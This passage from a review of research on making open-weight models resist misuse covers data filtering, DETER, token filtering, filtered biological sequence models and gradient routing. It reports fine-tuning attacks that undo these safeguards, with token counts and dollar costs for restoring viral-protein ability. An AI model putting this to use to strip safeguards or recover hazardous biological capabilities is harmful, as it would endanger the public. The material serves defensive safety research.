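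The theorem covers only defences that work by raising curvature. Filtering data presumably works more through distance, because a model that never learned a subject starts further from knowing it. Rosati and colleagues dismissed distance as an option, but they were considering models that had already learned the subject.

### Would broader or longer training help?

Designers of these methods can reply that nobody has yet developed them very far. TAR trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps and was weakest against attacks that its training covered poorly, such as LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues report that they could fix particular weaknesses by targeting them, and they expect future work to address the rest. Casper and colleagues note that each existing method trains against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that a more varied set might give more general protection. They also suggest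 running the training for much longer, or during pretraining, before the dangerous knowledge becomes entrenched in the weights.

Henderson's small experiment gives this some support, since 16 simulated steps protected against 1,000 real ones. TAR's record is evidence against it. Its designers tested against more than two dozen attacks and added new ones as these broke earlier versions, but Qi and colleagues still got past its protection by shuffling the data. Patching known attacks one at a time has a poor record in machine learning generally. Qi and colleagues compare it to research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, where published defences have for years kept failing against minor changes in the attack.

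The 2026 results make longer training look less promising if it only steepens the surface around the released weights, but they don't rule out training that changes what the model knows. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that methods applied after pretraining are fundamentally unable to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply. To find out, they propose, among other things, studying the inner workings of models that know nothing about a subject and using the findings to design better unlearning objectives.

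## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data last longer?

A model that never learned a subject should resist fine-tuning for longer than one whose knowledge is only suppressed, because an attacker has to teach it the subject from scratch. Experiments so far mostly support this, though the size of the advantage depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 project by EleutherAI (a research group that builds open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained some language models on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats, then attacked all of the models.

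### How a filter decides what to remove

The main training set held about 410 million documents, far too many for people to check and too many for a large language model to grade at a reasonable cost. The team therefore screened every document with a test that needed little compute, then ran a more careful test only on the documents it flagged.

The quick test checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. To build the list, the team started with 15,231 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons, collected by the makers of the WMDP benchmark. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to pick out terms that rarely appear in general text, then kept those that were common enough in these papers compared with general biology papers. A document with fewer than two listed terms goes straight into the training set, and about 92% of documents passed this way.

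The other 8% go to a classifier, a small model (ModernBERT-Large) that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the labelled examples of threat-related material were scientific papers, but the same information can appear in a lecture or an exam, so the team also trained the classifier on versions of the papers that a language model had rewritten in those forms. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and scores each from 0 to 1. The team set the threshold for rejection at 0.0105, so one faintly suspicious chunk is enough to reject the whole document.

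The second stage is useful because the keyword list flags a lot of harmless text. In the more varied of two tests, the list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Building and running the whole pipeline, including the second stage, added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model (about 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with 3.14 × 10²² for training).

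The main experiments compared two filters. The strong filter used only the keyword list and rejected every flagged document. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main training set and 9.36% from the set for annealing, a shorter final stage of pretraining on higher-quality text. The weak filter did the same for the main set but added the classifier during annealing, where it removed only 4.96%. The team filled that gap with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science in the data about the same. Every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

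### What the filtered models did not know

The team measured the result with the biology part of WMDP. Its questions cover specialised knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. One question is about which viral vector (a modified virus that carries genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. WMDP is a proxy benchmark because a model that can't answer such questions presumably also lacks the more dangerous knowledge from the same field.

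But a model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team also gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. The team then discarded the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly, which left 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the discarded questions and 43% on the rest, so a good part of an ordinary WMDP score reflects skill at taking tests. The same shortcuts presumably inflate scores in other studies that use the full benchmark.

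A second version of the test hides the options from the model. For each possible answer *a*, the testers calculate how likely the model is to produce it after the question *q*:

score(a) = (1/|a|) Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Here aₜ is the *t*-th token of the answer and |a| is its length. Dividing by the length avoids penalizing answers for being long. The answer with the highest score is the model's choice. The model never sees the four options together, so it can't compare them for clues.

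| Model | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | Options hidden | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing when the answer options were hidden, but nine or ten points above it when the options were shown, so they had either kept some knowledge or used clues that the team had missed. To check whether filtering had only made the models less familiar with multiple-choice tests, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice exercises. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them did not narrow.

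The filters had less knowledge to keep out of this model than they would with a commercial one. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full biology test, and its final score was 53%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 72%.

### How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

For the main attack, the team fine-tuned each model on all 24,453 papers in the WMDP collection of threat-related biology. This data is close to ideal for an attacker because it includes papers used to write the benchmark's questions. The team trained each model on the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the attack better than models with circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal processing of harmful text. By the team's estimate, filtering outperformed earlier defences by more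 than a factor of ten.

Filtering also passed the check that Qi and colleagues had proposed, which RepNoise and TAR had failed. Fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia articles soon disabled circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on threat-related biology.

Only one tampering attack worked surprisingly well against filtering. It altered the models' internal activity without changing their weights. The attack raised scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the version that hid the answer options. The team suspects that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

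The team ran its attack for 10,000 steps and used one learning rate in all the runs. Rosati and colleagues tested a filtered model from the same project, and it gave way after 126 steps at the highest learning rate they tried. Filtering may well be the most durable of these defences, but it isn't guaranteed to withstand 10,000 steps of every attack.

Besides withholding knowledge, the team tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the annealing data. One version changed the facts subtly, while another changed them so thoroughly that the text made little sense. This slightly slowed later fine-tuning on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the other tests. The false papers still contained the field's vocabulary, which the team thinks may have been enough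 to help the models guess.

### When the information comes in the prompt

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still read them in a prompt. To see how much this matters, the team had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. An expert would know the answers, and a non-expert could easily find them in the abstract. The team tested the models twice, once with only the questions and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

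The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupts how the model processes text on the subject, wherever that text comes from. The combination also held up better than filtering alone against prompts that contained worked examples and changes to the model's internal activity.

Every defence failed when the team fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts. This fits the earlier results on each method. Fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking fairly quickly, and the model can then use text about the subject again. The attacker can therefore skip the slow part of attacking a filtered model, which is teaching it biology.

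*Deep Ignorance* offers one reason not to worry too much about this, which is that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is more convincing for finding a single fact in an abstract than for a long project, in which a novice might need help choosing papers, understanding them and noticing mistakes. Casper and colleagues found that whether a model that lacks knowledge of the field could give that help had not been tested.

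More capable models could make the gap worse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, raise the possibility that a large enough model could learn a dangerous skill from a few examples in its prompt. They add that such a model would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to spot misuse. That helps a company that hosts its own model, but people who run an openly released model themselves can leave the monitor out.

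The ability to use supplied information can be an advantage in a hosted model. A company could train one model without the sensitive material and connect it to a specialist database only for customers it has vetted. A developer who publishes the weights can't control which documents people give the model.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. A news story about a drought may contain one sentence on food poisoning, and the filter has to keep or discard the entire story. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from scraps left in the English documents it was trained on.

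Their own method filters single tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve, since models small enough for their budget have no measurable ability in truly dangerous fields. A classifier first marks each token in the training data as medical or not. The model then trains to minimise

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the *t*-th token and mₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. The model therefore gets no credit for predicting medical words. In the first variant, loss masking, it still reads those words as context for the words that follow. In the second, removal, a placeholder replaces them and the model never sees them at all.

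Labelling tokens by hand would be very slow, so Rathi and Radford began with a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which respond to medical content. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two such features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a smaller classifier that needed little enough computing power to run on the whole training set.

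Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The effect of token filtering also grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training computation to match the error on medical text of a model trained with token removal, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

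The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model knows on release, not how hard it is to teach. Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. Undoing removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, while undoing loss masking took three times as many and undoing document filtering only 1.5 times as many. As models grew, undoing any of the methods took a smaller share of the original training computation, and this share fell most steeply for RMU.

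A model that lacks dangerous knowledge could plausibly be harder to control, because it has to recognise a dangerous question to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the 1.8-billion-weight models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones, probably because a model can easily tell familiar words from words it has hardly seen. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily train them to refuse questions on one branch and answer questions on another.

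Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspect and training a larger model on what is left, but the more aggressive filters lowered performance in all areas.

### Suppressing a subject while the model learns

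A filter only withholds material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of the rejected documents to use as examples of what the model should be bad at predicting. They also used medicine as the target domain, and removed the most medical documents until these made up 20% of the training text. Then, at every 50th step of pretraining, they added one step on documents from the most medical 5%, in the opposite direction. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

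ordinary step: θ ← θ − η·∇L_keep(θ)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c·η·∇L_target(θ)

An ordinary step moves the weights against the gradient ∇L to lower the error on text that passed the filter, while a suppression step moves them along the gradient to raise the error on medical text. The learning rate is η, and the suppression strength c is 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

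| Method | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, and DETER's advantage grew with each increase in size. The DETER model's error on general text was almost the same as an unfiltered model's.

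How little a model knew on release was a poor guide to how well it resisted attack. Before any attack, the largest RMU model was worse at medical questions than the DETER model, yet undoing its suppression took about one-fourteenth as many tokens. A test of DETER's optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the weights, showed something similar. The optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients. When Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary and suppression steps share these averages, the model's error on medical text rose sharply, but nearly all of the extra error vanished within the first few steps of the attack. Sharing also severely damaged the model's performance on biology, so they kept the averages separate.

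DETER's lead was smaller on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest two models well past the point where their PubMed error matched the unfiltered model's. By the end, DETER was no better than token filtering at limiting scores on these questions, though models trained with either method still scored lower than the model with document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining DETER with token filtering, which nobody has yet done.

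All of these amounts are tiny compared with the number of tokens used in pretraining. The largest model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or about 20 billion in total. The 2.09 million tokens that undid DETER are 0.010% of that, and the 0.10 million that undid filtering are about 0.0005%. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are less than 0.06% of its 550 billion pretraining tokens.

The figures of 0.10 million and 305 million do not show that one filter was 3,000 times stronger than the other, because they measure different things. The smaller is the point at which an attack succeeded, while the larger is the full length of an attack that the team judged the models to have resisted. The two studies also define success differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical paper, which a model can presumably get better at quickly by picking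 up the vocabulary and style of such papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer specialised questions, which depends on particular facts that may appear in only a few documents.

The attacks and models also differed. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that undid each defence fastest, and their largest model had about a seventh as many weights and had trained on a small fraction of the text. Methods can be compared fairly only within each study, where they all faced the same attack.

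### What filtering costs and which harms it suits

Anthropic has tried filtering the training data of its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six classifiers for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions on what to flag, but it was too expensive to run on a whole training set. They chose a much smaller model they had fine-tuned for the task, which did nearly as well.

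Chen and colleagues also had the large model double-check what the small one had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on weapons-related questions than models trained with no filter. They think this may be because they had tested the classifiers on AI-written documents, which differ from the real documents in a training set. A filter's accuracy on a test set may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect in pretraining.

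With the chosen filter, accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of a third because the margin above chance (25%) shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance in code, prose and general knowledge didn't drop significantly. But accuracy on the weapons questions was close to chance even without the filter, and a fall of 2.9 points is modest. The researchers also didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter's effect would last in an open-weight model.

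When Chen and colleagues made the filter stricter, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology. Similarly, in the DETER experiments, document filtering alone left the largest model's error on general questions almost unchanged but raised its error on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells", so the strong filter removes any page that mentions both, whatever its purpose. *Deep Ignorance* found no loss in unrelated abilities, but its measure of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the target. A vaccine researcher would probably notice a difference that these benchmarks don't measure.

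Removing text may also weaken a model more generally. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text and finds that, with enough computation, a language model can perform best when its training data isn't filtered. Safety filters have a different purpose, and a developer may accept somewhat worse performance to achieve it. Still, a developer with plenty of computing power and limited text has reason to keep the safety filter narrow.

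Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter didn't work, and may then have to start again. Filters also have to work on many languages and on images as well as text. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filtering. They may also be able to piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that are harmless on their own. Researchers don't yet know how serious these problems are for models as large as today's best.

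Filtering suits scientific knowledge better than tendencies such as toxicity, and a direct test supports this. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build safety into pretraining that starts with filtering out unsafe text. The *Deep Ignorance* team attacked two small models from that project, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to sway with a prompt full of examples of compliance. Some researchers argue that toxic training data can help, because toxicity is easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it well.

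*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that a model can pick up rudeness or compliance without any special knowledge, whereas precise facts come from only a few documents. This fits the results so far, but the models in the toxicity tests had only 1.7 billion weights, and the paper cautions against assuming that larger models would behave the same way.

Even within science, filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report weaker results for narrow topics than for whole fields, and an evaluation of gpt-oss found little benefit from the filter OpenAI had used. A list of suspicious words is also no use for filtering the protein or genome sequences on which some models are trained.

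It is less clear whether filtering would work for hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same knowledge whether someone wants to repair the flaw or exploit it, and much of that knowledge is ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to remove it might leave a model bad at writing secure code. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes experiments that used filtering as a baseline for cybersecurity, virology and nuclear physics. But these measured how well models predicted text on each subject, which doesn't show whether a model could break into a computer. The post also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

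Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants one version for the public and another for vetted virologists would ordinarily have to train two models. Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered model first, then continuing to train a private copy on the removed material. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so adding the material back should cost the developer much less than a second full run.

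## Does leaving out data protect biological design models?

Some AI models learn from proteins or DNA instead of text. Biologists can write a protein as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids, and can write DNA using just four letters. A protein or genome model trains by predicting missing or upcoming letters in natural sequences, much as a language model predicts words. Researchers then use it to estimate what a mutation would do, work out which parts of a folded protein touch, or propose new sequences.

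The abilities that let a biological design model help design a vaccine might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Refusal training doesn't transfer well to models that take biological sequences as input instead of written requests, so developers mostly rely on leaving viruses out of the training data. They can identify viral sequences because public databases label most sequences by organism.

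### Open models and their missing viruses

Evo 2 is the best-known example. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from across all forms of life. The Arc Institute, which led the project, reports more than 100,000 downloads from one website alone in *Evo 2*, its account of the model's first year. Outside scientists have used the model to study Alzheimer's risk and farm animals, and one group distilled it into a smaller version that uses 500 times less time and memory. Open release makes this kind of adaptation much easier. Biological models are also small compared with the leading chatbots, so a university laboratory can often run and modify them.

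Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes a similar choice for ESM3-open, a protein design model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. Its developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

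These precautions are voluntary. One outside expert praised the Evo team in The New York Times (2026) because developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere" on what to do. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) cites an estimate that developers ran biosecurity tests for fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases.

Evo 2 and ESM3-open are among the few biological design models that have been tested for the effects of leaving out data. Arc Institute found that the exclusions made Evo 2 perform worse on human viruses, and that its attempts to generate proteins from disease-causing viruses were "effectively random". ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, while its performance on other proteins changed little. But these results describe the models as released, and anyone can fine-tune them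 on the missing sequences.

### Putting the viruses back into Evo 2

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between at each position. Before fine-tuning, the model's median perplexity on these viruses was 3.84, barely better than the 4 that comes from guessing randomly among the four DNA letters.

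Fine-tuning brought the median down to 2.16 on the 110 training genomes, though some of that drop may be memorisation. On 12 genomes held back from training, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. A control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, which was not statistically significantly different from 3.55.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 evade antibodies. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore restored some ability, but not much.

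Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined how far such gains spread. When they fine-tuned the same model on some species of a virus genus, perplexity on a held-out species of that genus soon fell to the level of harmless sequences from the original training data. The gains carried over much less to a different genus in the same family. Perplexity on the held-out genus fell by about 20% in one family and didn't fall significantly in the other.

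Wei and colleagues also compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.034 to 0.164, which they call modest. A simple statistical model trained on Evo 2's internal activity reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, and they take this as a sign that relevant knowledge was present despite the filter. They may be partly right, but the same procedure scored roughly 0.10 when applied to Llama, a language model with no training on DNA sequences, so a good deal of the result came from the procedure and its training examples.

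Neither study had a version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included, so neither could measure how much ability the filter had removed or what fraction of it fine-tuning restored. Wei and colleagues compared Evo 2 with ESM-2, an unfiltered protein model with a different design and different training data. The studies also did not test whether fine-tuning made Evo 2 better at generating viral sequences.

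### Training the same model with and without viruses

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, supplied the missing comparison in October 2026. They trained ESM-2 models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each (a token here is one amino acid). Some models trained on the full set of 49.5 million protein sequences. Others trained on sets with progressively more removed:

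| What the filter removed | Share of sequences removed |
|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 0.88% |
| All viruses and closely related proteins from other organisms | 4.8% |

At 3 billion weights, they trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters.

The first of three measures was language modelling. The testers hide one amino acid at a time and check how much probability the model gives to the right one. For a protein *x* with *n* amino acids, the error is

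error(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | the rest of x)

The second measure was how closely the predicted ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, again as a Spearman correlation. The third was the prediction of contacts between amino acids that lie far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds.

The table shows what removing all viruses did to the first two measures on viral proteins.

| Model size | Increase in language-modelling error | Change in mutation ranking |
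|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 means the probability given to the right amino acid fell by about 16% on average. The changes in mutation ranking were statistically significant only for the two largest models. Contact prediction on viral proteins got worse in models with at least 150 million weights, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest.

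Filtering had a greater effect on larger models because they had more to gain from viral data. From the smallest model to the largest, mutation ranking on viral proteins improved by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally. Filtering changed language-modelling error on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 and slightly improved contact prediction on them at some model sizes. Protein models apparently need very little viral data to learn about other proteins, so this filter causes less loss of other abilities than many text filters do.

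### One family of viruses

Most of the damage was to one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In the largest model trained without viruses, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in error across families with at least 20 test sequences, and the next family accounted for less than 7%. Retroviruses were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation ranking got worse. The family that includes influenza barely changed.

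Filtering training data can remove only abilities that a model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered model predicted retroviruses far better than any other family, with an error of 1.05 compared with 1.64 for the next best, so filtering could worsen its predictions most there. The same pattern held more loosely across families in the two largest model sizes, where filtering tended to do more harm to predictions for families that the unfiltered model predicted well.

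The choice of test proteins also affects the result. Retroviruses made up about 3% of the viral sequences that the filter removed but 18% of the viral test set. A test set with the same mix of viruses as the removed data would presumably have shown a smaller average effect.

So the average is a poor guide to how well filtering protects against any particular virus. At 650 million weights, filtering raised the error by 0.361 on human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, but by only 0.070 on listed viruses other than influenza A and 0.008 on influenza A. The unfiltered model wasn't especially good at the listed viruses to begin with, so these small increases don't mean that the filtered model was good at them. ESM-2 is also weak on viruses compared with other protein models. Filtering might remove more ability from a stronger model, but researchers would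 have to measure that for each virus family.

When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, performance on the remaining families mostly held up. This helps developers who want to keep harmless virology capabilities, but it also means that a filter gives little protection against viruses nobody thought to exclude.

### What it cost to restore the ability

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted an ability as recovered once the model matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The most expensive ability to recover was language modelling at 3 billion weights, which took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, or 47 to 79 dollars at 4 dollars an hour. Average performance at ranking mutations recovered with less computation.

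The higher figure comes from a group of bacterial and unclassified viruses on which performance was slow to recover, so it isn't typical of all viruses. At 650 million weights, performance recovered sooner on the groups of viruses that infect humans. The result didn't depend on retroviruses, since performance on the other families recovered with a similar amount of fine-tuning when the researchers left retroviruses out of the data. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the loss was at most about a tenth of the gap it closed on viral proteins.

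They also fine-tuned the models on laboratory measurements that included no viruses, similar to the check for hidden knowledge that Qi and colleagues used on language models. This raised the largest filtered model's score for ranking mutations in viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, it closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so much of the gain probably came from getting better at ranking mutations in general, not from recovering anything specific to viruses.

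The dollar figures leave out the work of finding and preparing data. Maiwald and colleagues think this omission is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Obtaining the data may be the main obstacle to undoing a filter on text, but the public sequences remove that obstacle for proteins.

The exact numbers warrant caution. Each model was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could affect the comparison between model sizes. Training also stopped at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, while the effect of filtering was still growing. None of the three measures shows how much a model would help someone cause harm.

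### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

*Deep Ignorance* called for research on how filtering scales, and the first results conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to recover from filtering. Maiwald and colleagues report that in protein models this share grows with model size. The table gives their results for language modelling after the widest filter, with computation converted into tokens and dollars.

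| Model size | Tokens needed to recover | Share of pretraining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.14 billion | Under 0.05% | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

The share clearly rises with model size up to 650 million weights. Beyond that size, the ranges overlap because the researchers tested the largest model at only four points during fine-tuning. The dollar cost still rises because larger models need more computation per token.

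Part of the conflict is probably a matter of what each group divided by. Pretraining and fine-tuning the same model take about the same computation per token, so the share is roughly

share = tokens needed to recover / tokens used in pretraining

Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens, so the share of that number needed for recovery can rise only if recovery takes more tokens. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, by a factor of about 30 from their smallest model to their largest. Their share would fall even if recovery took ten times as many tokens, so both findings could be correct.

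This may not explain everything. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments on medical text, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as models grew, whereas in the protein models it rose. Maiwald and colleagues expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn faster. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind, and this outweighed their faster learning. The balance could easily be different for text. Settling the question would require training text and protein models with the same rule for how much data each size gets.

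The cost isn't a real obstacle for the biological models people use now, though Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become one for much larger models. The need for skill may not be much of an obstacle for long either. Righetti and colleagues argue that AI coding agents are making filters "increasingly brittle" by doing work that used to need a specialist. They still think the added risk from a fine-tuned Evo 2 is probably low, because other public models already do better on some tasks that matter for misuse.

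Both groups conclude that developers need to control access to the most capable models or to the data that would make them dangerous. The protein results give some support to controlling data, since the models performed well on a virus family only after training on that family. But most existing viral sequences are already public, so such controls would mainly help with data that laboratories have yet to produce.

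## Can a dangerous ability be confined to a part of the network that is left out of the release?

Filtering keeps dangerous text away from the model. A developer can instead let the model train on that text, steer what it learns into weights chosen in advance, and delete those weights before publishing the rest. The weights have to be deleted rather than switched off, because anyone who downloads the model could switch them back on.

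### Choosing which weights a text can change

In ordinary training, each text can change almost any weight, so knowledge of virology spreads through the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling this with masks. Training calculates a gradient for each weight, and the mask multiplies that gradient by a number, usually 0 or 1, before the weight changes. In simplified form, the update for a weight w on a text x is

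w ← w − η · m(w, x) · ∂L(x)/∂w

where L(x) is the model's error on the text, η is the learning rate and m is the mask. If m is 0, the text leaves that weight alone.

A toy network has a shared weight r and a removable weight f. Its target output is 1 for ordinary text and 3 for virology text. On virology text, the output is r + f, and training can change only f. On ordinary text, the developer switches f off, so the output is r, and training changes only r. Both weights start at 0, and each training step closes half the gap between the output and its target.

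| Step | Text | Output before the step | Target | r after | f after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virology | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Virology | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

With more steps, r settles at 1 and f at 2. The shared weight r then holds what virology has in common with other text, and the removable weight f holds the difference. Once the developer deletes f, the network outputs 1 for virology too, as it would if it had never been trained on virology text. Without the mask, virology text would also have changed r, and some of that change would have remained after the deletion.

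Cloud and colleagues used a looser rule in their language models, which let the removable neurons stay on during ordinary text and learn from it. The rest of the network therefore came to depend on them. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the error on general web text (by 1.94) more than on virology papers (by 1.69).

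A little further training repaired most of the general damage. After 32 steps on web text and up to 20 on two virology papers, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. This suggests that some of the damage was specific to virology, though training on two papers is a very weak attack.

A smaller experiment was less encouraging. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees. When they had labelled every such story, filtering those stories out of the training data resisted retraining best. After they adjusted for the general damage their own method did to the model, that method resisted retraining no better than RMU, an unlearning method.

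### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tightened the rule with selective gradient masking, which works in every layer and stops text labelled as dangerous from changing any shared weight. Some of the text known to be harmless trains the model with the removable part switched off, as in the toy example. All remaining text trains the whole network in the usual way.

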